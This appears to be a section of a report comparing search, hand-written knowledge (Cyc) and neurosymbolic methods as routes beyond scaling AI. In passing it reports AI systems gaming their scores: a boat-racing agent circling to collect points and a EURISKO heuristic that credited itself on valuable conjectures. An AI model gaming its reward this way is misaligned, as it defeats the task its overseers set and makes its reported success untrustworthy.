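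Searching is harder in poker than in Go because players can't see each other's cards. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, illustrate this with a coin game. Player 1 sees how a coin landed and can either sell it or play on. Selling earns 50 cents on heads and costs 50 cents on tails. If player 1 plays on, player 2 guesses the side, winning a dollar if right and losing a dollar if wrong. Player 2 should guess heads 25 percent of the time. If the two selling prices are swapped, player 2 should guess heads 75 percent of the time, even though the rules and payoffs for guessing are the same. So in such games, a program can't find its best strategy by looking only at the rest of the game.

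The method starts with a simplified version of poker that treats similar hands as the same. A computer solves this version in advance to get a rough plan. During play, it works out the rest of the current hand in finer detail, taking into account what the opponent could have gained by acting differently earlier. The table shows how much a perfect opponent could win against the resulting strategies, in thousandths of a big blind per hand, so lower is better. The games are cut-down forms of Texas hold'em, and the groups are the sets of similar hands.

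| Game | 200 groups, no search | 200 groups, with search | Far more groups, no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop hold'em | 88.7 | 9.6 | 9.1 (30,000 groups) |
| Large flop hold'em | 283.7 | 49.1 | 41.4 (30,000 groups) |
| Turn hold'em | 684.6 | 113.3 | 345.5 (20,000 groups) |

In the first two games, search helped almost as much as having 150 times as many groups. In the third, it helped far more than having 100 times as many. But search can also make play worse. A simpler version, which assumed that the opponent had followed the stored plan up to that point, raised the possible loss from 41.4 to 396.8 in large flop hold'em with 30,000 groups.

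Brown and Sandholm used the better method in Libratus, which beat four top professionals in 2017 by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands over 120,000 hands. Search wasn't the only reason it won. According to MIT Technology Review's *Noam Brown*, Libratus had also played trillions of hands against itself, and a third component looked for its weaknesses after each day of the match. The contrast between training and search is clearer in its successor, Pluribus. *Upping the Ante* estimates that training Pluribus would have cost about $144 in rented computing, but during play Pluribus used 28 processor cores for more than 20 seconds a hand.

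In his October 2024 TED talk, *AI Won't Plateau — if We Give It Time To Think*, Brown said that letting the program think for 20 seconds in a hand helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer, according to VoiceTube's transcript. The figures in the table are much smaller, but they count groups of hands rather than model size, so they don't contradict his. The value of search clearly depends on the game and on how researchers measure it.

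In Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), Brown said that the methods he and others had used in poker and Go were fairly specific to each game, and that a truly general way to use extra computation would unlock a lot of potential. He later worked on OpenAI's o1, which spends the extra computation on a long chain of thought, without an outside program choosing its next step from a tree. Brown's poker results are therefore good evidence that extra computation at inference helps, but weaker evidence that a general system needs explicit search. Extra thinking also requires an already capable model. According to the notes for Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, an interview with Brown, this kind of reasoning could only have happened after GPT-4.

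### Why a new problem might need search

Outside games, the argument for search is that a new problem may need new computation, however much the network has been trained. Training sets the network's parameters before anyone has seen the problem. It can prepare the network for common situations, but the answer to a hard problem may depend on a detail that no earlier problem shared, just as a chess position may depend on whether one particular sequence of moves wins a bishop. There are far too many such cases to learn an answer to each. A search works only on the case that has come up, and it can run longer on a difficult one.

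A believer in scale can accept this and reply that a chain of thought also uses computation on the case at hand. The remaining disagreement is whether a separate program should organise the work. A search program keeps an exact record of every option and applies the rules without mistakes, whereas a model that writes out its reasoning has to track the options in its own text and can lose one or misjudge the result of a step.

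A search program needs a model of what each action leads to and a way to score the results. AlphaGo Zero had both. Its programmers gave it the exact rules of Go, which determined the legal moves, the position after each one and the winner. Silver and colleagues list the rules first among the things someone would have to replace to use the program for another game.

Many everyday tasks have neither clear rules nor quick feedback. When a manager is deciding whether to launch a product in another country, for example, there is no complete list of possible actions, nobody knows how competitors will respond, and the results may take years to appear. A program could learn to predict the consequences, but its errors would add up. If each predicted step has a 95 percent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, a ten-step plan has about a 60 percent chance of going as predicted and a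 twenty-step plan about a 36 percent chance.

A poor score causes a different problem, because a thorough search will find the options that the score overrates. Transformer describes an early OpenAI experiment in which agents learning to race boats in a video game drove in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. They learned this by trial and error, but a search for the highest score could have found the same trick.

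Supporters of search reply that the results of many important tasks can be checked and that networks can learn to score the rest. A proof checker can confirm each step of a formal proof, and a computer can run code and test it. AlphaGo Zero relied on a learned score because, as *Learning to Play* notes, nobody had managed to write good rules for judging Go positions. DeepMind's later program MuZero also learned to predict the consequences of moves, so its search did not need the rules of the game.

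Liu's notes on Brown's Stanford lecture, *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, list ways to apply this to language models. A developer can sample many solutions and pick one with a verifier or a network trained to rate answers. The developer can also branch from partial solutions and use more computation on the promising ones. Without a verifier, developers usually take the most common answer. This raised the score of Google's Minerva model on a set of mathematics problems from 33.6 to 50.3 percent, but the gains stopped before 100 samples.

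A verifier can find correct answers that a majority vote would miss. Suppose a model gives the correct answer in 10 percent of its attempts and the same wrong answer in 30 percent. A majority vote will usually choose the wrong answer, and taking more samples makes this more likely. With a perfect verifier, a developer who takes 50 independent samples has a 99.5 percent chance of finding the correct answer.

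The reply works well for tasks that a program can check, but less well for others. AlphaGo Zero's network learned to score positions from 29 million games, each with a definite winner, but nobody has millions of product launches with clear results to learn from. Where answers can be checked, developers can also use reinforcement learning to train the model to reason by itself, so search being possible doesn't show that it is necessary. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried Monte Carlo tree search for its reasoning models and gave it up. Other researchers have trained chess networks that play well without search.

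### Who wants more than scale

Yann LeCun comes closest to arguing for explicit search. In Annelies Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, he says that language models have no real ability to search for an answer and calls chain of thought "very, very inefficient". For LeCun, reasoning means simulating the results of possible actions and planning at several levels. For example, someone planning a trip to Paris first decides how to get there and only later how to get to the airport, without thinking about individual muscles.

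LeCun wants to do this planning in a world model, a network that learns to predict how the world changes. His design compresses video into a more abstract description and predicts how that description will change, rather than predicting every pixel. A planner could then compare possible actions by their predicted results, much as AlphaGo Zero compares moves. Transformer reports that a robot using a version of this design, Meta's V-JEPA 2, followed instructions to move objects it had never seen before. So far such planning works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

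LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop the approach (Brown University, 2026). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* reports that he was still calling language models a dead end in July (Dina, 2026). His claim that they can't search at all is hard to reconcile with recent results, such as the OpenAI model in Brown's slides that reasoned for hours and performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. His complaint about inefficiency is more plausible, but AMI Labs' funding is not evidence that a world model would do better.

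David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, emphasizes learning more than search. He left DeepMind in 2026 and raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, a company that aims to build systems that learn entirely from their own experience, without imitating people. AlphaGo Zero's results offer some support for this approach. His team trained a second network of the same design on human games. This network predicted 54 percent of professional players' moves, compared with 49 percent for the self-taught network, but the self-taught program needed less than a day of training to beat it.

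However, AlphaGo Zero learned from experience in an unusually suitable setting, where it could play millions of games quickly and each one ended with a clear result. Search chose the moves in those games and provided the training targets for the network, so its success is evidence for learning and search together. Silver's company has no product yet, and it will have to find experience for its systems to learn from in areas where the rules are unknown and success is hard to define.

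Demis Hassabis, a co-author of both papers, is less committed. He gives about even odds that big ideas are still missing, and Transformer reports him saying that existing techniques might scale up to general intelligence "with some innovation". Google DeepMind is pursuing several possibilities. It continues to scale up language models, and in early 2025 it announced plans for very large models that simulate the world. Its Genie 3 model turns a written description into a scene that an AI agent can move around in, though only for a few minutes and with few possible actions. Planning a product launch, or even a trip to Paris, would require a much longer and more reliable simulation.

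## The case for hand-written knowledge and how Cyc works

AlphaGo Zero's programmers could give it the exact rules of Go, but nobody has a rule book like that for everyday life. Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, thought people could write most of one. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand as statements of logic from which a program can draw conclusions. He worked on it until he died in 2023.

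### Why Lenat turned to common sense

Lenat came to the idea after two of his own programs stopped making discoveries. In the mid-1970s he wrote AM, which looked for interesting ideas in mathematics. It started with about 115 concepts from set theory and some 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. For example, if AM had found very few examples of a concept, one heuristic added the task of trying a slightly looser version to its list. AM scored each task by the reasons for doing it and chose the one with the highest score. It reached the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Lenat followed the runs and named the concepts he recognised.

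Then AM stopped producing interesting results. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and John Seely Brown explain that each new field AM opened up needed its own powerful heuristics, which AM could not discover.

*EURISKO* describes Lenat's next program, of the same name, as learning new heuristics as well as new concepts. In 1981 the program helped him win a tournament of Traveller, a game of space battles, with 96 ships against opponents who typically had about 20. Lenat gave himself 60 percent of the credit because he weeded out bad heuristics every morning. One heuristic had earned nearly the top score by adding its own name to the discoverers of every valuable conjecture. Like AM, EURISKO eventually stopped finding much that was new, because its heuristics for making heuristics were also limited. Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987) observed that AM had seemed to promise automated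 super-mathematicians, but they never appeared.

Lenat concluded that people keep having ideas because they can borrow from everything else they know. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985), the first published plan for the project, gives the example of a doctor who thinks of a disease as an enemy. The comparison suggests containing the infection, and a military rule about infiltrators might have a medical counterpart that nobody has tried. A program can use the comparison only if it has knowledge of both war and medicine.

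Expert systems gave Lenat another reason. These programs store specialists' if-then rules and can be very good within their subject. Dendral, a chemistry program begun in the 1960s, works out a molecule's structure from laboratory measurements. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) show how the number of structures Dendral had to consider for a molecule with 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom changed as its builders added knowledge.

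| Knowledge added | Structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| Number of bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 |
| Basic principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for reading nuclear magnetic resonance data | 1 |

With only one structure left, there is nothing to search. The table slightly overstates the benefit of knowledge, because the last row reflects new measurements of the molecule as well as the rules for interpreting them. Still, it shows why Lenat put knowledge ahead of search.

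Expert systems could fail absurdly outside their subject. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagine a program for skin diseases that examines a ten-year-old car with reddish spots and diagnoses measles. An engineer with an unfamiliar circuit, by contrast, can fall back on general electronics, then on a comparison with leaking pipes, and finally on hitting it.

Lenat and colleagues explain the problem with a rule from a medical system: if a patient says yes when the doctor asks about a symptom, conclude that the patient has it. The rule looks sensible to anyone who knows what doctors and questions are, but the program has only the labels and would behave the same if they were F083 and F002. When a patient lies about drug use, somebody has to add an exception by hand.

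Lenat wanted Cyc to derive such exceptions itself, so that nobody would have to write them specifically for medical interviews. Its builders would record that a medical interview is a kind of questioning, and that questioning is a kind of communication. Communication requires a listener who can understand the message and a speaker who wants to convey it, and a useful answer depends on accurate memory. By negating each condition, Cyc could derive that the rule fails if the patient misunderstood the question, did not want to tell the truth or remembered wrongly.

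### Priming the pump

The plan had three stages. People would write out common-sense knowledge by hand until the system had enough to understand ordinary text. It would then learn by reading, with less and less help. Once it had learned what people already knew, it would run its own experiments.

Lenat (1995), in a progress report also called *CYC*, argues for starting with hand-written knowledge because a program needs common sense before it can learn by reading. If the police arrest demonstrators because "they" fear violence, "they" means the police, but if "they" advocate violence, it means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both cases, so a reader has to use knowledge about police and demonstrators to tell who is meant. Lenat thought that statistics about words could not settle such cases, but believers in scale think they can.

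Cyc's builders first planned to encode about 400 very different articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, and then some 30,000 more by copying and editing the ones already encoded. They began with a short entry on coke, a hard, porous fuel used in blast furnaces. Lenat and colleagues list facts the entry leaves out because every reader knows them: each half of a split piece of coke is still coke, fuel usually gets used up, and people run industrial processes because the products are worth more than the materials. The team later decided that these unwritten facts mattered most, since a computer can look up the written ones.

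The reading stage was due to begin in the mid-1990s. Shortly before his death, Lenat wrote *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023) with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. The paper still describes people checking every statement by hand. By then the project had taken 2,000 person-years and, according to Yuxi Liu's *Cyc*, had cost $200 million.

To find missing knowledge, Cyc's staff read random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer relied on what the reader already knew. For example, a text might say that someone led a horse into a barn while "its head" was still wet. Readers know that "its" refers to the horse, and that it would refer to the barn if the phrase were "its roof". From this, a staff member might note that horses have heads and barns don't, and then generalize the statement to "animals have heads". In the same way, "different horses don't share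 a leg" becomes "different physical objects don't share physical parts".

Such generalising saves a lot of writing. Suppose Cyc has to work out that Bullwinkle the Moose and Mickey Mouse are different individuals. The statement that no moose is a mouse would help, but covering every pair among 10,000 common kinds of living things would take a hundred million such statements (half that if each pair counts once). Lenat's team instead gave Cyc the biologists' tree of living things and a rule to assume that two groups have no members in common unless one lies inside the other. The rule applies to moose and mice, which are on separate branches, but not to moose and mammals, because moose are mammals.

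### Writing knowledge in logic

Stephen Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World with Logic*, remarks that Aristotle and Leibniz would have found the basic idea familiar. Cyc's language, CycL, is based on predicate logic, which has symbols for properties and relations and for words such as "every", "some", "and" and "not". It separates sentences that look alike in English. "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother" have the same grammar, but all Swedes have the same king and they do not all have the same mother. In logic, the difference lies in the order of the symbols:

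- King: ∃x ∀y (Swede(y) ⇒ king(x, y))
- Mother: ∀y (Swede(y) ⇒ ∃x mother(x, y))

Here ∃x means "there is an x" and ∀y means "for every y". The king formula requires the same x for every y, while the mother formula allows a different x for each y.

Cyc began with a simpler format, in which each concept had a form with slots, such as the colour of coke. This format was awkward for relations between three things, such as Austin being between Dallas and San Antonio, and for one country's beliefs about what another country wants. CycL can express both. It also allows statements about statements, which makes it a higher-order logic.

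Nearly everything in Cyc is true only by default. For example, you can usually see a person's nose but not their heart, though heart surgery is an exception. At first, Lenat's team gave each statement a number for how certain it was. But nobody knows whether the right number for noses is 0.99982, and Lenat reports that the scheme becomes unmanageable when dozens of people make up such numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules.

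Cyc instead collects arguments for and against each answer and uses further rules to choose between them. Suppose most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but most residents of the city of Vitoria speak Basque. If Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, Cyc finds an argument for each language. It chooses Basque because a fact about Vitoria is more specific than a fact about Spain.

Cyc keeps conflicting beliefs apart by putting its statements into contexts, which Lenat called microtheories. There are several Jedi in the Star Wars context and none in the real-world context, and Cyc can answer questions in either without a contradiction. A context can also hold what one person or group believes, so Cyc can reason about a mistaken belief without treating it as true. Before moving a statement to another context, Cyc has to check the statement's assumptions. The statement about noses assumes some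 light, so it does not apply in a context of total darkness. Contexts also save writing, because statements in the 2023 context don't have to start with "in the year 2023".

Lenat also used contexts to avoid some old philosophical problems. He wanted theories that worked in ordinary cases, even if they would not satisfy a philosopher, so his team wrote several small theories instead of one general theory of time or causality. The philosopher Jack Copeland (1997), in *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering*, calls the results disappointingly weak. His examples include causality, reasoning from inconsistent beliefs and the frame problem, which is how to determine what stays the same when something changes.

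### A parent sees a first step

Lenat and Marcus work through a small example. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling?

The situation goes into logic first. There is a person p with a daughter d, and p sees an event e in which d walks. There is no earlier event in which d walked. Cyc also needs six pieces of common sense:

- **A1.** People love their children.
- **A2.** Finding out that someone you love has achieved something significant makes you happy.
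- **A3.** When something makes you happy, you smile.
- **A4.** Taking your first step is a significant achievement.
- **A5.** If you see an event, you know who is acting and what they are doing.
- **A6.** A person's daughter is one of their children.

Each of these has a form in logic. A1, for example, becomes:

∀x ∀y ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

In words, whenever a person x has a child y, x loves y. The symbol ∧ means "and".

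The program assumes the opposite of what it hopes to establish, namely that p is not smiling, and looks for a contradiction. At each step it combines statements by choosing values for their variables that make them match, such as p for x and d for y in A1. Lenat and Marcus give the opening steps and the final contradiction. The whole chain can run like this:

| Step | Combines | Result |
|---|---|---|
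| 1 | A6 and A1 | People love their daughters |
| 2 | Step 1 and the situation | p loves d |
| 3 | A5 and the situation | p knows that d is walking |
| 4 | A4 and the situation | d has achieved something significant |
| 5 | A2 and steps 2, 3 and 4 | p is happy |
| 6 | A3 and step 5 | p is smiling |
| 7 | Step 6 and the assumption | Contradiction |

The assumption must therefore be false, so p is smiling. If a user asks why, Cyc can print the chain in rather stilted English.

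The six rules, read strictly, leave a gap at step 5. A5 ensures that the parent knows who is walking, but not that the parent knows the child has never walked before. Without knowing that, the parent would see nothing special in the child's walking. Another rule, perhaps that parents usually know whether their child can walk yet, would fill the gap. Gaps like this help explain why Cyc needed tens of millions of statements.

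### Expressiveness, completeness and speed

With six rules, the program soon finds the right combinations, but with tens of millions, a single round of inference could produce tens of billions of new statements, nearly all irrelevant to the question. Even if only 100 combinations looked useful at each step, there would be 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, ways to build a ten-step argument. So the inference engine has its own search problem, which Wolfram thinks Lenat at first considered the main difficulty. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Douglas Lenat*, Lenat says formal logic explains how a machine can reach the conclusions a person would, which leaves the separate problem of reaching them quickly enough.

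No system can express everything that people can say and also quickly derive everything that follows from it. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can always determine whether a statement follows from given axioms, even in first-order logic, which is simpler than CycL. A program can eventually find a proof if one exists, but if none exists it may run forever, and its user can't tell whether to keep waiting. In a higher-order logic, on the usual interpretation, no program can derive everything that follows, however long it runs.

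Most designers of symbolic systems give up expressiveness. A knowledge graph, for example, stores simple links between pairs of things, such as a country and its capital. A program can follow these links quickly, but the format can't express what one person hopes that another believes. Lenat gave up completeness instead, so Cyc can miss a conclusion that follows from its own statements.

To make Cyc fast enough to use, his team separated what Cyc contains from how it reasons. Every statement has a version in CycL. Many also have versions in special formats, each with a small inference engine that handles one kind of problem. Cyc had 20 of these engines in 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. One deals with relations that form chains, such as location. To establish that Austin is in the Milky Way, a general program might have to go from city to state to country to planet and so on. The special engine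 stores all the indirect locations in advance, so it can look up the answer in one step. Other engines solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations.

To answer a question, Cyc picks the fastest engine that can make some progress, adds the result to what it has, and repeats this until it has an answer or runs out of time. When a new application is too slow, the team shows Cyc's long chain of reasoning to human experts and asks how they avoid so many steps. The team often turns the experts' answer into another engine.

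Cyc's last resort was a general theorem prover that could in principle work on any statement in CycL. In a footnote to Lenat and Marcus, Lenat admits that over a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out, and that this had been happening for decades. His team switched it off in about 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

The footnote fits poorly with Lenat and Feigenbaum's earlier proposal that intelligence requires no sophisticated new way of controlling a program's reasoning, because knowledge and a standard program to apply it would be enough. In practice, Cyc depends on a large collection of shortcuts that people worked out one at a time, much like the expert-built programs in Sutton's history. Lenat and Feigenbaum counted methods of reasoning as a kind of knowledge, so the shortcuts don't refute their proposal. But the shortcuts greatly increase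 the amount that people have to write.

### What hand-written knowledge offers

The strongest argument for Cyc is that a user can check its answers. Cyc records each step of its reasoning and the source of each fact and rule. A doctor who doubts a conclusion can find the premise that led to it, and a programmer can correct that premise without retraining anything. A language model can also generate an explanation, but it may not match the computation that produced the answer.

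Logic also handles "every", "not" and "believes that" exactly, even when a sentence combines several of them. CycL can distinguish failing to prove a statement from proving it false. It can represent Ukraine's hopes about America's beliefs about Russia's plans and keep all three separate from the facts. A rule applies to a case nobody has described before just as it does to a familiar one.

Lenat's argument about unwritten knowledge is more specific to common sense. Almost nobody writes that people believe cats can breathe, because everyone takes it for granted. His column for Cognitive World gives other examples, such as the rule that if you own something, you own all its parts. If text leaves out what readers already know, a model trained on text may never learn it, however large it is. Lenat and Marcus report that ChatGPT gave a wrong answer in 2023 when they asked whether Vladimir Putin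 believes that cats can breathe, but one mistake by a chatbot from that year is weak evidence about 2026 models.

They also list sixteen abilities that a general AI would need before people could trust it with decisions where mistakes are costly.

| Area | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Explanation, deduction, induction, analogy, and inference to the best explanation |
| Precise language | Words such as "every" and "some"; phrases such as "hopes that" and "believes that" |
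| Changing or disputed information | Revising conclusions, weighing arguments for and against, and keeping contexts apart |
| Minds | Modelling what other people know and want, and what the system itself knows and can do |
| Practical use | Explicit ethics, enough speed, enough language and physical skill, and broad, deep knowledge |

According to Lenat and Marcus, the language models of 2023 struggled with most of these. The list suits Cyc, since Lenat had spent four decades building it, and the paper gives no test scores for either kind of system. The list also demands more than this report's definition of general intelligence. For example, an explanation should lead back to first principles and name the source of every fact, though Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that people rarely ask this of each other. A system could therefore match people at most intellectual tasks and still not meet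 these requirements. They also acknowledge that Cyc's knowledge was often too thin, its English was worse than ChatGPT's and its answers were slower.

### When every step is only usually true

Cyc's premises are true only by default, so even if the logic is perfect, an argument becomes less reliable as it gets longer, just as a plan built on uncertain predictions does. Cyc often builds arguments a hundred steps long. Even if each step held 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, all hundred would hold only 37 percent of the time. The conclusion might still be true for some other reason, but the argument would not be a good reason to believe it. Cyc mostly avoids numerical probabilities, so it can't directly calculate how weak a long argument has become.

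Lenat and Marcus accept that a long chain of this kind can lead to an error. They suggest that logic and language models could check each other. They would be suspicious if a model predicted something that no logical argument supports, or if Cyc derived something that people have hardly ever written.

The suggestion that a model could check Cyc's conclusions conflicts with the case for Cyc. If people leave out what everyone knows, then a conclusion's absence from human writing is poor evidence against it. Such a check would also cast doubt on any new discovery. A project with the Cleveland Clinic used a more convincing safeguard. Cyc built chains of causes that might link a genetic mutation to a disease, and some chains predicted intermediate signs, such as slightly raised vitamin D, that researchers could look for in patients' records. Finding such a sign would make the whole chain more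 likely to be correct.

### Joining Cyc to a language model

Lenat and Marcus expect a trustworthy general AI to combine both approaches, and they make five proposals for joining Cyc to a language model:

- **Checking.** Cyc could look for arguments against a model's statements and reject invented ones.
- **Training data.** Cyc could derive millions or billions of common-sense statements that people never write down, and developers could train models on them. It might also filter falsehoods out of the training text.
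- **Translation.** A model could turn English sentences into draft statements in CycL, which Cyc would correct and add to its knowledge base.
- **New conclusions.** Cyc could take the statements in a conversation, work out what follows from them and pass the results to the model.
- **Explanation.** Cyc could supply the steps and sources behind an answer.

Most of these require a reliable way to turn English into CycL. Cyc's team asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. In the resulting formula, the date touched the object and "you" was missing, although the formula looked nearly right at first.

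One ingenious proposal for improving translation from English into CycL uses Cyc's existing ability to turn its own statements into passable English. A model could translate that English back into CycL, and a program could compare the result with the original statement, so Cyc's knowledge base would provide millions of exercises with known answers. Cyc could also catch some mistakes by itself, such as a statement that a date is touching an object. It would have more trouble with a translation that makes sense but means something different from the English, because its inference engine would reason from that statement in the same way as from the right one.

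## The case for joining neural networks with symbolic systems

Lenat and Marcus wanted to join Cyc to a language model because each system did well at things the other did poorly. Many supporters of neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with a symbolic method, start from an older argument about how thought works. That argument doesn't depend on Cyc or any other store of hand-written facts.

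### The argument from variables

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn criticised the neural networks of their day. They pointed out that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They explained this by saying that thoughts have parts, as sentences do, and that the mind can put anyone it can think of on either side of "loves". *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent version of the idea, in which people learn a limited stock of concepts and rules and recombine them into an endless number of new thoughts.

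Nothing in the design of a neural network guarantees this. A network could learn to represent John loving Mary and have no way to represent Mary loving John. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that someone could build a network that combined parts in the right way, but said it would only be a new kind of hardware for running a symbolic system.

Someone who believes scale is enough can accept that, because if training makes a large network work like a symbolic system, nobody has to add one. The dispute is then about whether training will do this. Gary Marcus, later a co-author of Lenat's, addressed that question in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. He argued that much of thought consists of applying operations to variables. A variable is a placeholder, such as x, and the operation works the same way whatever fills it.

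One of his examples is a network trained to copy four-digit binary numbers. During training it sees only even numbers, which end in 0, such as 1010 and 0110. When then shown 1111, people who have seen the same examples usually answer 1111, but a standard network of the time answers 1110. The correct last digit was 0 in every training example, so the network learned to output 0 there every time. Training never changed the connections from the last input, because it changes a connection in proportion to the signal passing through it, and that signal was always 0. The network therefore fits every training example without having learned the general rule of copying its input.

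This failure depends on the network's design. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so what it learns about copying at one position can carry over to others. The example shows that a network can fit its training data without learning the rule behind it, but not how often large transformers do so.

### What Marcus argues now

Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, reject the idea that scaling is all AI needs. They say progress probably requires joining neural networks with symbolic methods, mainly because reliable answers about the world require a model of the world. They add that this will not be enough. They think logical reasoning must still work when names or symbols change, while language models may do well on tasks that appeared in their training and struggle with slight variations. They conclude that a separate logical solver is unavoidable.

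That conclusion is stronger than their evidence. They cite a 2022 study of planning and two 2025 studies, from Apple and Salesforce, in which language models had trouble carrying out long procedures. These failures show that the models lacked something, but better training might also supply it. Multiplication is an operation on variables, and in October 2026 the models that Mohsenvand tested multiplied numbers of up to 20 digits without a mistake.

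In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus says that advance is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He calls it neurosymbolic because ordinary if-then code surrounds the language model, but people disagree about whether such code should count. He describes neurosymbolic AI as only a starting point. His 2020 article *The Next Decade in AI* called for hybrid systems, extensive knowledge, reasoning and models of the world, and he thinks developers have so far achieved only the hybrid systems.

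### Ways to combine them

The word "neurosymbolic" covers many kinds of system. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) summarises a lecture in which the computer scientist Henry Kautz listed five categories. In the first, a neural network takes in symbols, does all the processing and produces symbols as output. An ordinary language model fits that description, since words are symbols. Most supporters of neurosymbolic AI also want a symbolic program to do part of the reasoning, or at least to shape what the network learns.

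Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues that language models are good at suggesting plans but can't reliably check them. In his LLM-Modulo design, a model proposes a plan and separate programs test it. Suppose the task is to put a red block on a blue one, but a green block is on top of the red one. The model proposes picking up the red block. A checker that contains the rule "only a block with nothing on it can move" rejects the plan and returns the reason, and the model's next plan moves the green block first. No plan that breaks the checker's rules gets through, but somebody has to supply those rules, and the model may never produce a plan that passes.

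François Chollet wants a network to guide a search for programs. His ARC-AGI puzzles show a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule could be a short program such as "find the largest shape, rotate it and colour it red". With 100 possible operations and five steps, there are ten billion programs to try. If a network can narrow each step to five likely operations, only 3,125 remain. AlphaGo Zero uses a network in much the same way to pick promising moves. The risk is also similar, because the search fails if the network leaves out an operation that the answer needs. If the search succeeds, the solver has an exact program that it can run on any new grid.

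A neural network can also handle perception while a symbolic program does the reasoning. Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher, told Scientific American about a system that answers questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. A neural network identifies the objects, and a symbolic program works out the relations between them. Mao says that a network on its own needs 700,000 training examples to reach 99 percent accuracy, while the combined system needs a tenth as many. With 7,000 examples, the combined system still gets 92 percent right.

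Other researchers build rules into a network's training. Suppose a traffic light must show either red or green, never both, and a network given a photo assigns red a probability of 0.7 and green 0.2. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance that exactly one light is on is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.62. A method called semantic loss adds the negative logarithm of this number, about 0.48, to the error that training reduces. This penalty pushes the network toward answers that fit the rule, but as Belle and Marcus acknowledge, the trained network may still break it. A program that checks each answer before anyone uses it offers a firmer guarantee.

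### AlphaGeometry

Supporters of neurosymbolic AI often point to AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for the geometry problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best school students. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, describe how a language model and a deduction engine take turns:

1. The engine applies its rules of geometry to the problem until it either reaches the goal or runs out of new conclusions.
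2. If it has not reached the goal, the language model suggests an addition to the diagram, such as a new point.
3. The engine adds the point and starts deducing again.

For example, suppose a triangle ABC has two equal sides, AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine fails to find a proof, so the model adds D, the midpoint of BC. The engine then derives that BD equals DC. The triangles ABD and ACD also share the side AD, so all three pairs of sides match. The triangles are therefore congruent, and the angles at B and C are equal.

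Choosing which point to add is the hard part because there are infinitely many possibilities and no rule of deduction picks one. Few geometry proofs exist in a form that a computer can read, so Trinh and colleagues used the engine to make training data. They generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, let the engine derive what followed, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it needed. Some proofs used points that were not needed to state the conclusion. The researchers moved these points from the problem into the proof, where they served as examples of useful additions. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which included such an addition.

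The team tested AlphaGeometry on 30 IMO problems from 2000 onwards.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Wu's method, which turns geometry into algebra | 10 |
| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with additions suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with additions chosen by human-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

AlphaGeometry did slightly worse than an average IMO gold medallist would. Its trained language model helped the symbolic engine solve 11 more problems than the engine solved alone, compared with one more for GPT-4. Search also mattered. The system's total fell to 21 problems when it kept only the eight most promising sequences of additions to the diagram at a time, instead of the usual 512.

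Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, report that AlphaGeometry2 solved 84 percent of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54 percent for its predecessor, and outperformed the average gold medallist. Both the language model and the symbolic engine had improved. The new model was based on Google's Gemini, and the new engine took about 3.4 seconds on a set of test problems that had taken the old one nearly 20 minutes.

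The new engine could also handle two names for the same point. Suppose lines a and b cross at X, and the task is to prove that X lies on a certain circle. The model can suggest a new point X′ where line a meets the circle. If the engine proves that X′ also lies on line b, then X′ must be X, and X is on the circle. This can be much easier than proving the claim directly.

AlphaGeometry2 still needs each problem to be written in a specialized formal language, which covers 88 percent of those IMO problems and excludes inequalities and three-dimensional geometry. When Chervonyi and colleagues used Gemini to translate the 44 problems that the language can express, it succeeded on 33. As with Cyc, translating ordinary language into logic is a large part of the difficulty.

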